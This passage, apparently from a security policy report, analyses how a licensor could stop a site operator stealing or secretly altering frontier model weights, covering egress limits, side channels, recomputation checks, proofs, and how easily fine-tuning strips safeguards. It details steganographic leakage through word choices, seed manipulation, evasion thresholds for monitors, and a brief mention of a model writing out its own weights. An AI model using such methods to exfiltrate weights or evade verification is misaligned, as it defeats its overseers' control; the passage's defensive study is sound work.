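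Somebody must be able to raise the cap, and that person can undo the protection. Anthropic's rule for access to its weights is a reasonable model. The employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person approves, and the permission expires automatically. Thiergart and colleagues also require two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. At a licensed site, the second person would have to work for the licensor or the verifier, because a dishonest management could supply two obedient employees. Critics of Anthropic's cloud arrangements made the general point in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the weights are at most as secure as the company that hosts them.

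The operator will object that it will lose business if it has to wait for the licensor's approval during a surge in demand. The operator and licensor could agree in advance on a temporary increase in the cap that ends automatically. Doubling the example site's cap for six hours would let out an extra 250 GB, a quarter of the uncompressed model, so the licence should also limit how often the cap can be raised.

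### Maintenance, logs, backups and updates

Technicians who log in remotely also need some outgoing capacity. Greenblatt expects this traffic to be tiny, but an uninspected allowance of 5 GB a day is enough to transfer the 1 TB model out in 200 days. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 20 people working on AI safety sent out a combined total of roughly 0.7 GB a day through their use of AI models. At that rate, sending out 1 TB would take nearly four years.

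The same limit of 0.7 GB a day would do little to protect the results of fine-tuning. A common method stores them in a small add-on file, called a LoRA, instead of changing the whole model. Rinberg and colleagues put such files at 10 to 200 MB, so one could leave the site in 20 minutes to 8 hours. The file is useless without the original weights, but an egress limit would hardly hinder someone who already has them.

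Full logs can stay on site, where the verifier can read them, while only counts and alerts go out. Crash reports need care because they may contain a copy of a server's memory, including the weights. The site never has to send out a backup of the weights, since the licensor has the original. Backups of customer records can leave from machines that have no access to the model.

Model updates travel inwards, so an egress limit barely slows them. A 10-gigabit line can deliver 1 TB in about 13 minutes. Greenblatt suggests using cables that physically carry data in only one direction. However, a dishonest operator could record the encrypted file on its way in and keep that copy outside the site, and would then need to smuggle out only the key. The licensor could avoid this by delivering the weights on sealed drives, or by adding a second layer of encryption whose temporary key both ends erase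 once the file has arrived.

### Drives, discarded hardware and searches

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) states that weights must leave either physically or through the internet connection. Tightening the cap on the connection makes physical removal more attractive. A pocket-sized drive holds the example model uncompressed, and the formula for T does not apply when someone carries that drive out of the site.

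Greenblatt proposes a building with thick concrete walls and one entrance, from which nothing leaves except people. Guards would search and scan everyone on the way out, and staff would work in groups of five and watch one another. He concedes that a metal detector could miss a storage device made without metal. Thiergart and colleagues call for entrance chambers that stop one person from following another through the door, and for at least two vetted people to be present wherever staff can reach the protected systems. If the operator is dishonest, the guards would also have to report to someone other than the operator.

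A rule that nothing leaves the site is hard to keep when parts fail and suppliers want them back. Anthropic's security measures include secure destruction of storage media. At a licensed site, the verifier could record every drive's serial number on arrival and watch the drive being destroyed. An undeclared drive would escape this check and could hold a readable copy of the model.

Inspectors have to open servers to find undeclared drives, and opening a random sample works much better against cheating on a large scale than against a single stolen copy. If a fraction p of the servers contains an undeclared drive, and inspectors open n servers at random and never miss a drive, they find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose the example site has 125 servers with eight chips each. If ten of them contain undeclared drives, opening 20 gives a better than 80 per cent chance of finding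 one. But a thief needs only one drive, and the chance that it is in one of the 20 opened servers is 16 per cent.

### Radio, sound and power lines

Computers emit radio waves and sound and draw a varying electric current, all of which can act as side channels, carrying data past the meters on the cable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) collects measurements of their speed. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second through a 15 cm concrete wall. At that speed, sending out the example model would take about two and a half years, or three months with tenfold compression. With purpose-built equipment, researchers have used ultrasound to send more than 17 million bits a second through about 6 cm of steel, enough to move the uncompressed model in under six days.

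MIRI proposes limiting leaks to a few thousand bits a second, because stopping every signal would cost far more. At 5,000 bits a second, leaking 1 TB would take about 50 years, or about five years if the data were compressed tenfold.

The defences rely on a basic result of information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

The largest number of bits a channel can carry each second is C = B log₂(1 + SNR), where B is the width of the frequency band in hertz and SNR is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. Metal enclosures weaken the signal, jammers add noise, and sensors force a thief to transmit at lower power to avoid detection. Limiting a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second requires keeping the signal's power below a millionth of the noise's.

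MIRI would put sheet metal around each group of eight racks, with jammers and sensors inside, filters on the power cables, and a gap in the cooling water so that it cannot conduct sound or current. It estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, at most about half a per cent of the price of the racks. With 72 chips to a rack, the example site would have 14 racks in two groups, so the parts would cost $70,000 to $300,000, not counting guards and inspectors. MIRI also considers taking ten racks apart to look for hidden devices, which could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The operator of a 14-rack site would be unlikely to agree to that.

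The power cables look like the weakest point. Commercial filters let low frequencies through, and MIRI estimates that the cables serving one group of racks could together carry up to 4.3 million bits a second, enough to send the whole model off the site in about three weeks. MIRI proposes adding a noise source to each cable to close that gap. It also found the price of the filters hard to determine. Its estimates come from three weeks of research, without a prototype.

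The plan assumes an operator that has accepted monitoring and will cheat only when it is unlikely to be caught. A state that expels the inspectors can carry the servers away openly. Rinberg and colleagues speculate that an egress limit, combined with enclosures that destroy the chips if opened, might give the owner time to recover the equipment, but they doubt this.

MIRI's tolerance of a few thousand bits a second is low enough for weights but far too high for encryption keys. At 5,000 bits a second, a 32-byte key can leave in a twentieth of a second. Attackers can also work out keys from a chip's power use or radio emissions, and according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. A site that tolerates small leaks therefore also has to stop the encrypted file from getting out.

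## Recomputing a sample of the operator's outputs

An egress limit counts bytes regardless of their content, and the example site's customers need about as many bytes a day as the model's weights take up. A thief who controls the inference servers could therefore send the weights out inside the model's answers. Raw rows of numbers would be easy to spot, but steganography, which hides a message in innocent-looking material, is harder to notice. For example, wherever the model could reasonably write either "big" or "large", the thief's program could use one word for a 0 and the other for a 1, and an accomplice with a customer account could read off the bits. A filter that looks for improbable wording would find little to flag.

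A verifier can check an operator's output by running the request again. When the next word could be "big" or "large", a properly run server uses a random number to pick one. Computers generate such numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out which word the server should have picked. Hiding data in the output or altering the model leads to different words.

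### How a seed fixes the choice of words

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, picks each token with a method called the Gumbel-Max trick:

chosen token = the token i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is a random number for that token, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the text is. The seed determines every gᵢ. At temperature zero the random term disappears, so the server always picks the token with the highest score.

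A rerun still differs slightly from the original. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, a tiny difference can also change which parts are used. Most of these differences don't affect the output, but when two possible next tokens have nearly the same score, a small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

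*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. For *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. About 95 per cent of the points in the resulting texts had only one continuation, and most of the others had two. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machine, 99.8 per cent of the points had only one continuation.

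The verifier avoids the problem of diverging texts by feeding the prompt and the operator's finished answer through the model in one pass, instead of writing a new answer. This pass gives the model's scores at every position, based on the words that came before it in the operator's text. The verifier then adds the random numbers from the seed to these scores and compares its pick with the operator's at each position. Chips typically process text three to five times faster this way than when they write token by token, so checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it.

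### From a score to a limit on the leak

Rinberg had a part in both the text-compression study in the previous section and this earlier paper, which he and his co-authors revised in March 2026. Their system works as follows:

1. A gateway between the inference servers and the customers logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and the software.
2. A separate verification server draws logged jobs at random and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
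3. For each token, it estimates how likely honest rounding differences were to produce that token with that seed.
4. It labels tokens above a chosen threshold safe. A token below the threshold is "suspicious" if it ranks among the model's top few choices before the random numbers come in, and "dangerous" if it does not.
5. The security team investigates when the labels depart too far from the normal pattern.

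Rinberg and colleagues added the ranking in step 4 because the likelihood estimate alone gave the worst possible score to about 0.1 per cent of honestly generated tokens from one of their models.

The labels also limit how much a thief can send. A choice among N acceptable tokens carries at most log₂ N bits, so a position where only one token would pass carries none. A suspicious token from the top eight carries at most three bits, and a dangerous one about 16, because it could be any token in the vocabulary. The sum over all positions is an upper limit on what the thief can send, whatever hiding scheme he uses.

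They also derive limits from a simplified model in which 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. This leaves the thief about 0.02 bits per token, roughly 1/800 of the 16 bits available without a check. The result holds only if the accomplice does not know the seed and the thief has little time to search for convenient answers. They present another theorem as stronger, but it gives 0.86 bits for the same values, so the printed formula probably contains an error.

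### Results on four small models

The measurements covered two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two mixture-of-experts models from the Qwen family. They used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the 30-billion-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief who stayed within the limits could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. At the example site, 0.5 per cent of the daily 1,000 GB is 5 GB, so a theft that would have taken one day takes 200, as in the previous section. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the check only slightly.

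Those conversations were ordinary. An accomplice could send prompts that produce more near-ties, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much that would help. A frontier model is also far larger than anything they tested, and may run on a more complicated arrangement of chips that produces more variation even when the operator is honest.

The paper gives two different rates for false positives, the honest tokens that the check wrongly labels dangerous. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or one token in 100, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. A chart in the appendix uses per cent, which suggests that the lower rate is the intended one. That rate excludes the suspicious tokens, which could make up almost another 0.5 per cent.

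At the example site, recomputing 1 per cent of the traffic means checking 2.5 billion tokens a day. The check would wrongly label 250,000 of them "dangerous" each day at the lower false-positive rate and 25 million at the higher one. No security team could investigate each label, so the verifier needs a rule for combining them.

### Turning labels into an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left that rule to whoever deploys the system. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest one, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Over 250 answers, it raised a false alarm on at least 98 per cent of honest streams for every model. It also missed every thief who did not know the seed, because such thieves used only tokens near the top of the model's ranking, which counted as suspicious rather than dangerous.

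Their own test collects evidence over many answers. On honest traffic, they first measure how often an answer contains a mismatch at a position where the two leading tokens were not close to a tie. Rounding rarely explains such a mismatch. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not, q is a cautious estimate of the honest rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor fixes before it sees the answer. The full test runs seven of these counts, each with a different idea of "close", and averages them. Honest traffic gives the evidence no tendency to grow, while a steady excess of mismatches makes it multiply. The alarm sounds at 200. The chance that honest traffic ever sets it off is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

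This test caught every thief who lacked the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who has the seed can restrict the leak to near-ties, and whether the test caught him then depended on the model. It always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but never caught one of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 200-fold slowdown.

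At the example site, 0.030 bits on each of 250 billion tokens comes to just under 1 GB a day. Stealing the uncompressed model at that rate would take almost three years, but a thief who could compress it sixteenfold would need only about two months. A real site might do better than this trial, since it would produce 250 answers almost at once and could measure its honest rate on far more than 125 answers. But the 1 per cent guarantee assumes that the prompts and software stay as they were during that measurement, and a dishonest operator can change both.

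Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slow leaks can still expose small secrets. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a 32-byte key takes about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

### How many jobs to recompute

Suppose the verifier recomputes a random share p of the logged jobs, and k of the logged jobs are illicit. The chance that the sample contains at least one illicit job has the same form as the chance of finding a hidden drive by opening servers:

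1 − (1 − p)^k

If each job has a 1 per cent chance of being recomputed, the chance of recomputing at least one of 300 illicit jobs is about 95 per cent. That chance falls to 26 per cent with 30 illicit jobs and 1 per cent with only one.

The formula gives the chance of catching the operator only if recomputing an illicit job always exposes it. If recomputation exposes an illicit job only one time in ten, p is effectively 0.1 per cent, and the operator can run 3,000 illicit jobs before the chance of catching it reaches 95 per cent. A test that accumulates evidence over many answers, like the one above, requires more than one illicit job in the sample. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1 per cent of all messages carry hidden data, 460 random draws give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such message, and 12,460 draws give the same chance of including at least 100.

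Sample size seldom limits the detection of bulk theft. The example site produces about 500 million answers of 500 tokens a day. If a thief uses one in 100,000 of them, the daily log contains 5,000 illicit jobs. A 1 per cent sample is practically certain to include some of these, but whether the verifier recognises them depends on the scoring.

Recomputing one per cent of the operator's outputs takes roughly 48 to 80 chip-hours a day. The site runs 24,000 chip-hours a day, so generating that share takes 240, and checking an output takes between a fifth and a third of the compute needed to generate it. One eight-chip server can hold a copy of the example model and supplies 192 chip-hours a day, which is more than enough.

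This arithmetic applies only to logged jobs. The verifier cannot sample a job the operator didn't log, even when p is 100 per cent, so someone has to establish separately that the log is complete.

### Detecting a changed model

Karvonen and colleagues used the same comparison to check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. Their score, Token-DiFR, is the total ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ for the verifier's pick minus the total for the provider's token, so it is zero when the two tokens are the same. They cap extreme values and average the score over a batch of tokens.

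The tests covered three models of 8 to 30 billion weights and were mainly for quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. A batch of 300 tokens was enough to tell a four-bit version from the original almost perfectly. A milder change, storing only the model's working memory of the conversation in eight bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Most tokens gave no evidence, because a slightly altered model often writes the same token as the original more than 95 per cent of the time.

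The check is less sensitive when the verifier has to tolerate more variation between honest runs. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, Karvonen and colleagues found that the averaged score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the 30-billion-weight Qwen model. It no longer could when they accepted results from several types of chip as honest. A licensor that already approves the exact software image could therefore make the check more sensitive by also specifying the chips.

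None of the altered set-ups was a fine-tuned model, so how well the check detects fine-tuning has to be inferred. Fine-tuning that changes how the model writes in general should show up much as quantisation does. Fine-tuning that only removes refusals on one dangerous subject may barely change answers about insurance claims, which would make up nearly all of a random sample of a bank's traffic. The verifier could add test prompts on the dangerous subject, but a dishonest operator would still answer everything on the log with the approved model and keep the altered one for private use. A clean result means that the sampled answers fit the approved weights, but it doesn't show whether there are other weights on the site.

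Knowing the seed makes the check much harder to fool. Without it, a verifier can only test whether the text is about as predictable as the model's text should be. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until the average predictability of its text matched the expected value.

### Fingerprints and commitments

Other methods have the operator record values from inside the model as it runs. TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues, packs the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer into a short code, which a verifier with the weights can recompute. Activation-DiFR, a variant by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the internal values with a random projection. It detected four-bit quantisation from two tokens. In their hardest comparison, where the provider and verifier used different chips, it needed about 7 bytes per token to detect eight-bit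 working memory almost perfectly, while TOPLOC needed 32.

These fingerprints cannot reveal hidden data, because a thief can write any text he likes, run it through the genuine model and record genuine fingerprints for it. At 7 bytes per token, the fingerprints of the example site's output would also be larger than the text itself, so the verifier would have to read them inside the building to stay within an egress limit.

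In a commit-and-audit scheme, the operator fixes its claims in advance and proves them only on request. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes one in which the provider publishes a cryptographic hash of its model, a short string that would change if the model did, and stores the scores behind each choice of token, about 1 KB per token. The auditor sends requests like any customer, then identifies itself after receiving an answer and demands a proof. The scheme is suited to catching a provider that quietly substitutes a cheaper model for everybody, but not a thief with an accomplice, because the auditor checks the answers to its own requests and the stolen data goes out in the answers to the accomplice's.

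Commitments can require very little computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a whole calculation by a Llama model with 7 billion weights took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method adds 0.97 per cent to the provider's work for one run through the model. Both papers' methods save work by checking only selected parts of the calculation, so a licensor would want to know how small a change could go undetected.

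### Proofs that do not reveal the weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave the claimed result without revealing its secret inputs. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and attaches a proof to an answer, and anyone can check the proof against the commitment. In 2025, both Rinberg's and Karvonen's teams called this impractical for language models because proof systems then needed hundreds or thousands of seconds per token. In April 2026, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* still put the overhead at 1,000 to 10,000 times ordinary inference.

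In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster research prototype. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the overhead as 72 to 94 times. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. One H100 chip processed about 110 tokens a second, each proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), one use Anthropic has in mind is helping regulators who allow only approved models.

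Infobae also reports that the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and can only prove answers from a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and does no random sampling. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers produced in the usual way matched that version at every position. An operator would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

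According to *Sable* (Solberg 2026), a FlashProve proof covers a single token by default, and an optional setting covers the whole answer with a looser test. Such a test accepts more than one token at some positions, and an operator could hide data in the choice between them. A licensor worried about theft would need a measured limit on how much data could be hidden this way, like the one Rinberg and colleagues provide for recomputation.

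Solberg's own system proves every token of an answer, including the random sampling and where the answer stops, but takes 41 to 50 times as much computing as the calculation itself. It works on models of about 30 billion weights. It is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so it is unsuitable here unless the proofs stay in a sealed room. Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to provide zero-knowledge proofs for ordinary serving with random sampling, which is what a licensor would want. However, the paper is a single-author preprint that leaves part of its secrecy argument open, and the system needs independent testing.

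*Maverick* (2026) moves the checking to the customer's own computer and adds no work for the server. This protects customers against a cheating provider, but it doesn't help when the customer is a thief's accomplice, who would not report a failed check.

| Method | What it can detect | Extra cost | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing with the seed (Token-DiFR and similar) | A changed model, wrong settings, and much of the data hidden in answers | Logging, plus one fast pass per sampled answer | Weights, seeds, prompts and answers |
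| Internal fingerprints (TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR) | A changed model, but no tampering with the choice of words | From under 1 to 54 bytes per token in tests, plus one fast pass | Weights, prompts, answers and fingerprints |
| Commit-and-audit, as in *IMMACULATE* | A changed model, in answers to the auditor's own requests | About 1 KB stored per token, plus a proof on demand | A commitment to the model |
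| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | An answer that does not fit the committed whole-number model | About 72 to 94 times ordinary processing | The commitment, prompt, answer and proof |

For the example site, proving a 1 per cent sample at FlashProve's overhead would keep roughly 140 to 320 chips busy all day, while recomputing it takes part of one eight-chip server. With proofs, however, the checker never has to hold the weights. The proofs would also have to stay on site, because the sample contains 5 million answers and about 53,000 proofs would use up the whole daily output of 1,000 GB.

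### Assumptions behind the check

Rinberg and colleagues list five conditions:

1. The verification server runs its code correctly.
2. The log records every message truthfully, and nobody can alter it later.
3. The attacker can neither predict nor influence which jobs the verifier samples.
4. The verification server does not itself leak the weights.
5. The attacker cannot choose or influence the random seeds.

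These five were written for a company defending its own servers against an intruder. At a licensed site, the attacker may be the operator itself, which controls all five from the start.

The condition about seeds is needed because an operator could otherwise try 1,024 seeds for one request and convey ten bits by choosing which answer to send. Every token in that answer would pass the check. This takes 1,024 times the normal computation, which is far too much for stealing a whole model but feasible for a 32-byte key. The paper's general threat model, which lets outside customers set the seeds, contradicts its detailed assumptions, which forbid it. A licence should also forbid it and have the verifier's equipment generate each seed from a secret key.

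The scheme does not cover physical theft, stolen backups, developers' computers or side channels such as the timing of messages. It also does not protect against distillation, in which a customer trains a new model on the answers, or against a model that writes out its own weights as part of its normal behaviour. Neither team tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one confirms them, though both sketch how to extend the check to it. Until someone shows that the extension works, a licensor that wants the tested version has to ban a technique that often makes a service 1.5 to 2.5 times faster.

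### Who runs the check in the operator's building

A careless but honest operator can run the check itself, and has reason to, because recomputing a sample should expose faults early. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks. To guard against a dishonest employee, the operator needs a separate team to run the check, with its own machines and passwords, so that one person cannot tamper with both the answers and the check.

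If management may be cheating, the verifier has to own the verification server and control the gateway that keeps the log. The operator should also commit to the day's log before the verifier draws the sample, so that the operator cannot alter the entries for jobs it knows will be checked.

The licensor could do the recomputing at its own premises, where it already has the weights. A sample of one per cent of the example site's answers would be 10 GB a day, plus the prompts. But those texts belong to the operator's customers, and a bank that paid to keep its data in its own building will not want a sample of it sent to an AI company. The recomputing could instead be done on a sealed server on site, which should output only a short verdict. This avoids sending out customer data, but it puts another readable copy of the weights in a building that the licensor distrusts, and that copy needs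 the same protection against physical attack as the rest.

Recomputing outputs is harder for a regulator or foreign inspector, because the licensor will probably not give them the weights. Either could accept recomputation on a sealed machine that both sides have examined, or ask for zero-knowledge proofs and pay for the chips needed to generate them.

The check also has to run quickly enough to stop a theft in progress. A thief who ignores it and fills every answer with stolen data can send out the example model in a day or two, so the verifier has to process its sample within hours and have the authority to close the outgoing line. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest holding back each answer until it passes, and regenerating it if it fails. That would require checking all the traffic instead of 1 per cent of it, which would take a fifth to a third as much computing as generating the answers,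 and every customer would wait longer for a reply.

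## How little fine-tuning restores a dangerous capability

Recomputing logged answers cannot reveal an altered copy of the model that the operator runs without logging. Whether a verifier could notice the operator making that copy depends on how much work the alteration takes. Most of the evidence on this comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. An operator who can read a licensed model's weights is in the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

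A licence that bans dangerous fine-tuning may be meant to prevent three different things:

- **Removing refusals.** The model knows the answer, but its developer trained it to decline.
- **Recovering suppressed knowledge.** The model learned the subject, and its developer then trained it to do badly on it.
- **Teaching missing knowledge.** The developer kept the subject out of the training text, so the model never learned it.

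### Why the three need different amounts of training

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) collects evidence that language models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict huge quantities of text. Developers teach refusal afterwards, with far fewer examples. An operator can therefore remove refusals without teaching the model anything about weapons or hacking. The operator only has to change the model's general tendency to refuse, and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that a few harmful examples can be enough.

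Suppressed knowledge takes somewhat more work to restore, though much of it is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied circuit breaking to a model with 6.9 billion weights. This method scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous text. When they then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the suppression soon stopped working. Those articles could not have taught the model about biological threats, so it must have kept the knowledge.

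If the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, the new training data has to supply it, so the operator needs more text and somebody able to collect it. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of 24,453 documents related to biological threats, a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material. The set's makers had reported spending more than $200,000 on their project's datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to cost an attacker more than computing does. The need for such data would hold back a criminal more than a state, which may already employ the experts and own the documents.

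### Stripping the refusals from published models

In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free software tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Its report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), says the altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. According to figures the tool's creator gave the newspaper, people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. Such models are easy to find. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, counted more than 8,000 results for the usual search term on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

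An "abliterated" model has been edited to stop it refusing requests, without any fine-tuning. A licence that forbids only "training" would arguably permit this edit, and a verifier who looked only for training runs would miss it.

Hossain and colleagues tested the removal of safeguards more systematically. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant model that has lost much of its ability is of little use to a criminal. They rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, by how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

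An honest operator can weaken the model's safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, states that fine-tuning on commonly used, harmless data can erode them. A bank that fine-tunes the model on mortgage data may therefore end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests, and somebody has to test for that before the bank uses it.

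### OpenAI's attempt at the worst case

Removing refusals is the cheapest thing a determined attacker could do. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out what an expensive attack would achieve (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

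The researchers first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0 per cent, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking.

The altered model's scores rose substantially on many biology tests, mostly because it no longer refused to answer and used a web browser. On OpenAI's own four tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of that year, by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average.

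Fine-tuning hardly changed the hacking results. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice challenges, and its score on professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time.

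OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that, even after this training, the model did not reach the level OpenAI calls High in either field. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

This result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but much less so about a licensed frontier model. Extra training could not give gpt-oss hacking skills that it largely lacked. A stronger model may already have those skills, with only its refusals and other safeguards preventing their use. According to the Financial Times report, Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The main concern with such a model is the ten-minute kind of alteration.

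Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed the true worst case. They had little specialist data and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, so they barely tested what an attacker could do by teaching the model knowledge it lacked.

### Training the weights to resist

A licensor would have less to check if the weights resisted tampering. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues published a training method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less.

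Developers of such defences have often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, where one step is a single adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that the best defences held for only several hundred steps when outside researchers ran the attacks. Part of the gap is probably because developers test a narrower range of attacks than a determined outsider would try. TAR was among the five hardened models that failed in *TamperBench*. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use it because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

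Some attacks bypass this kind of defence. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that TAR and a similar method, SEAM, kept the success rate of harmful requests below 10 per cent, but two techniques involving no fine-tuning raised it to between 16 and 97 per cent. The defences had left the harmful knowledge in the weights and only made it harder to reach by fine-tuning.

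### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a model that had no dangerous knowledge for fine-tuning to recover. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only how they filtered the text. The strongest filter removed the 8 to 9 per cent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about these threats but no worse on tests of unrelated knowledge.

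The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the documents related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. O'Brien and colleagues say this is not a large amount in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

Several studies in 2026 revisited filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, confirmed that filtering is harder to undo than unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose a subject. The tests used models of 1.8 billion weights, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Undoing a filter on whole documents took about 1.5 times as much text as undoing a common unlearning method, and undoing a filter that removed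 individual words took about 13 times as much.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the *Deep Ignorance* result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They applied a mathematical change to the filtered model that took little compute. It left the model's answers the same but made it learn faster. After 293 fine-tuning steps, the altered model got 69.3 per cent of its training questions right, against 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model and 58.5 per cent for the filtered model without the change. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

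Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. On questions held back from training, which are the better test of knowledge, the changed model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60. The runs were short, with three repetitions each, and the results varied by several points. Licensors still have reason to be wary of a figure like "10,000 steps", because it depends on how hard the attacker has tried to make each step effective.

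*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured the dollar cost of undoing a training data filter. The models it tested predict parts of proteins instead of words, and the filter removed all proteins from viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but the study trained only one model of each kind and left out the cost of finding the data. The paper estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost less than $100.

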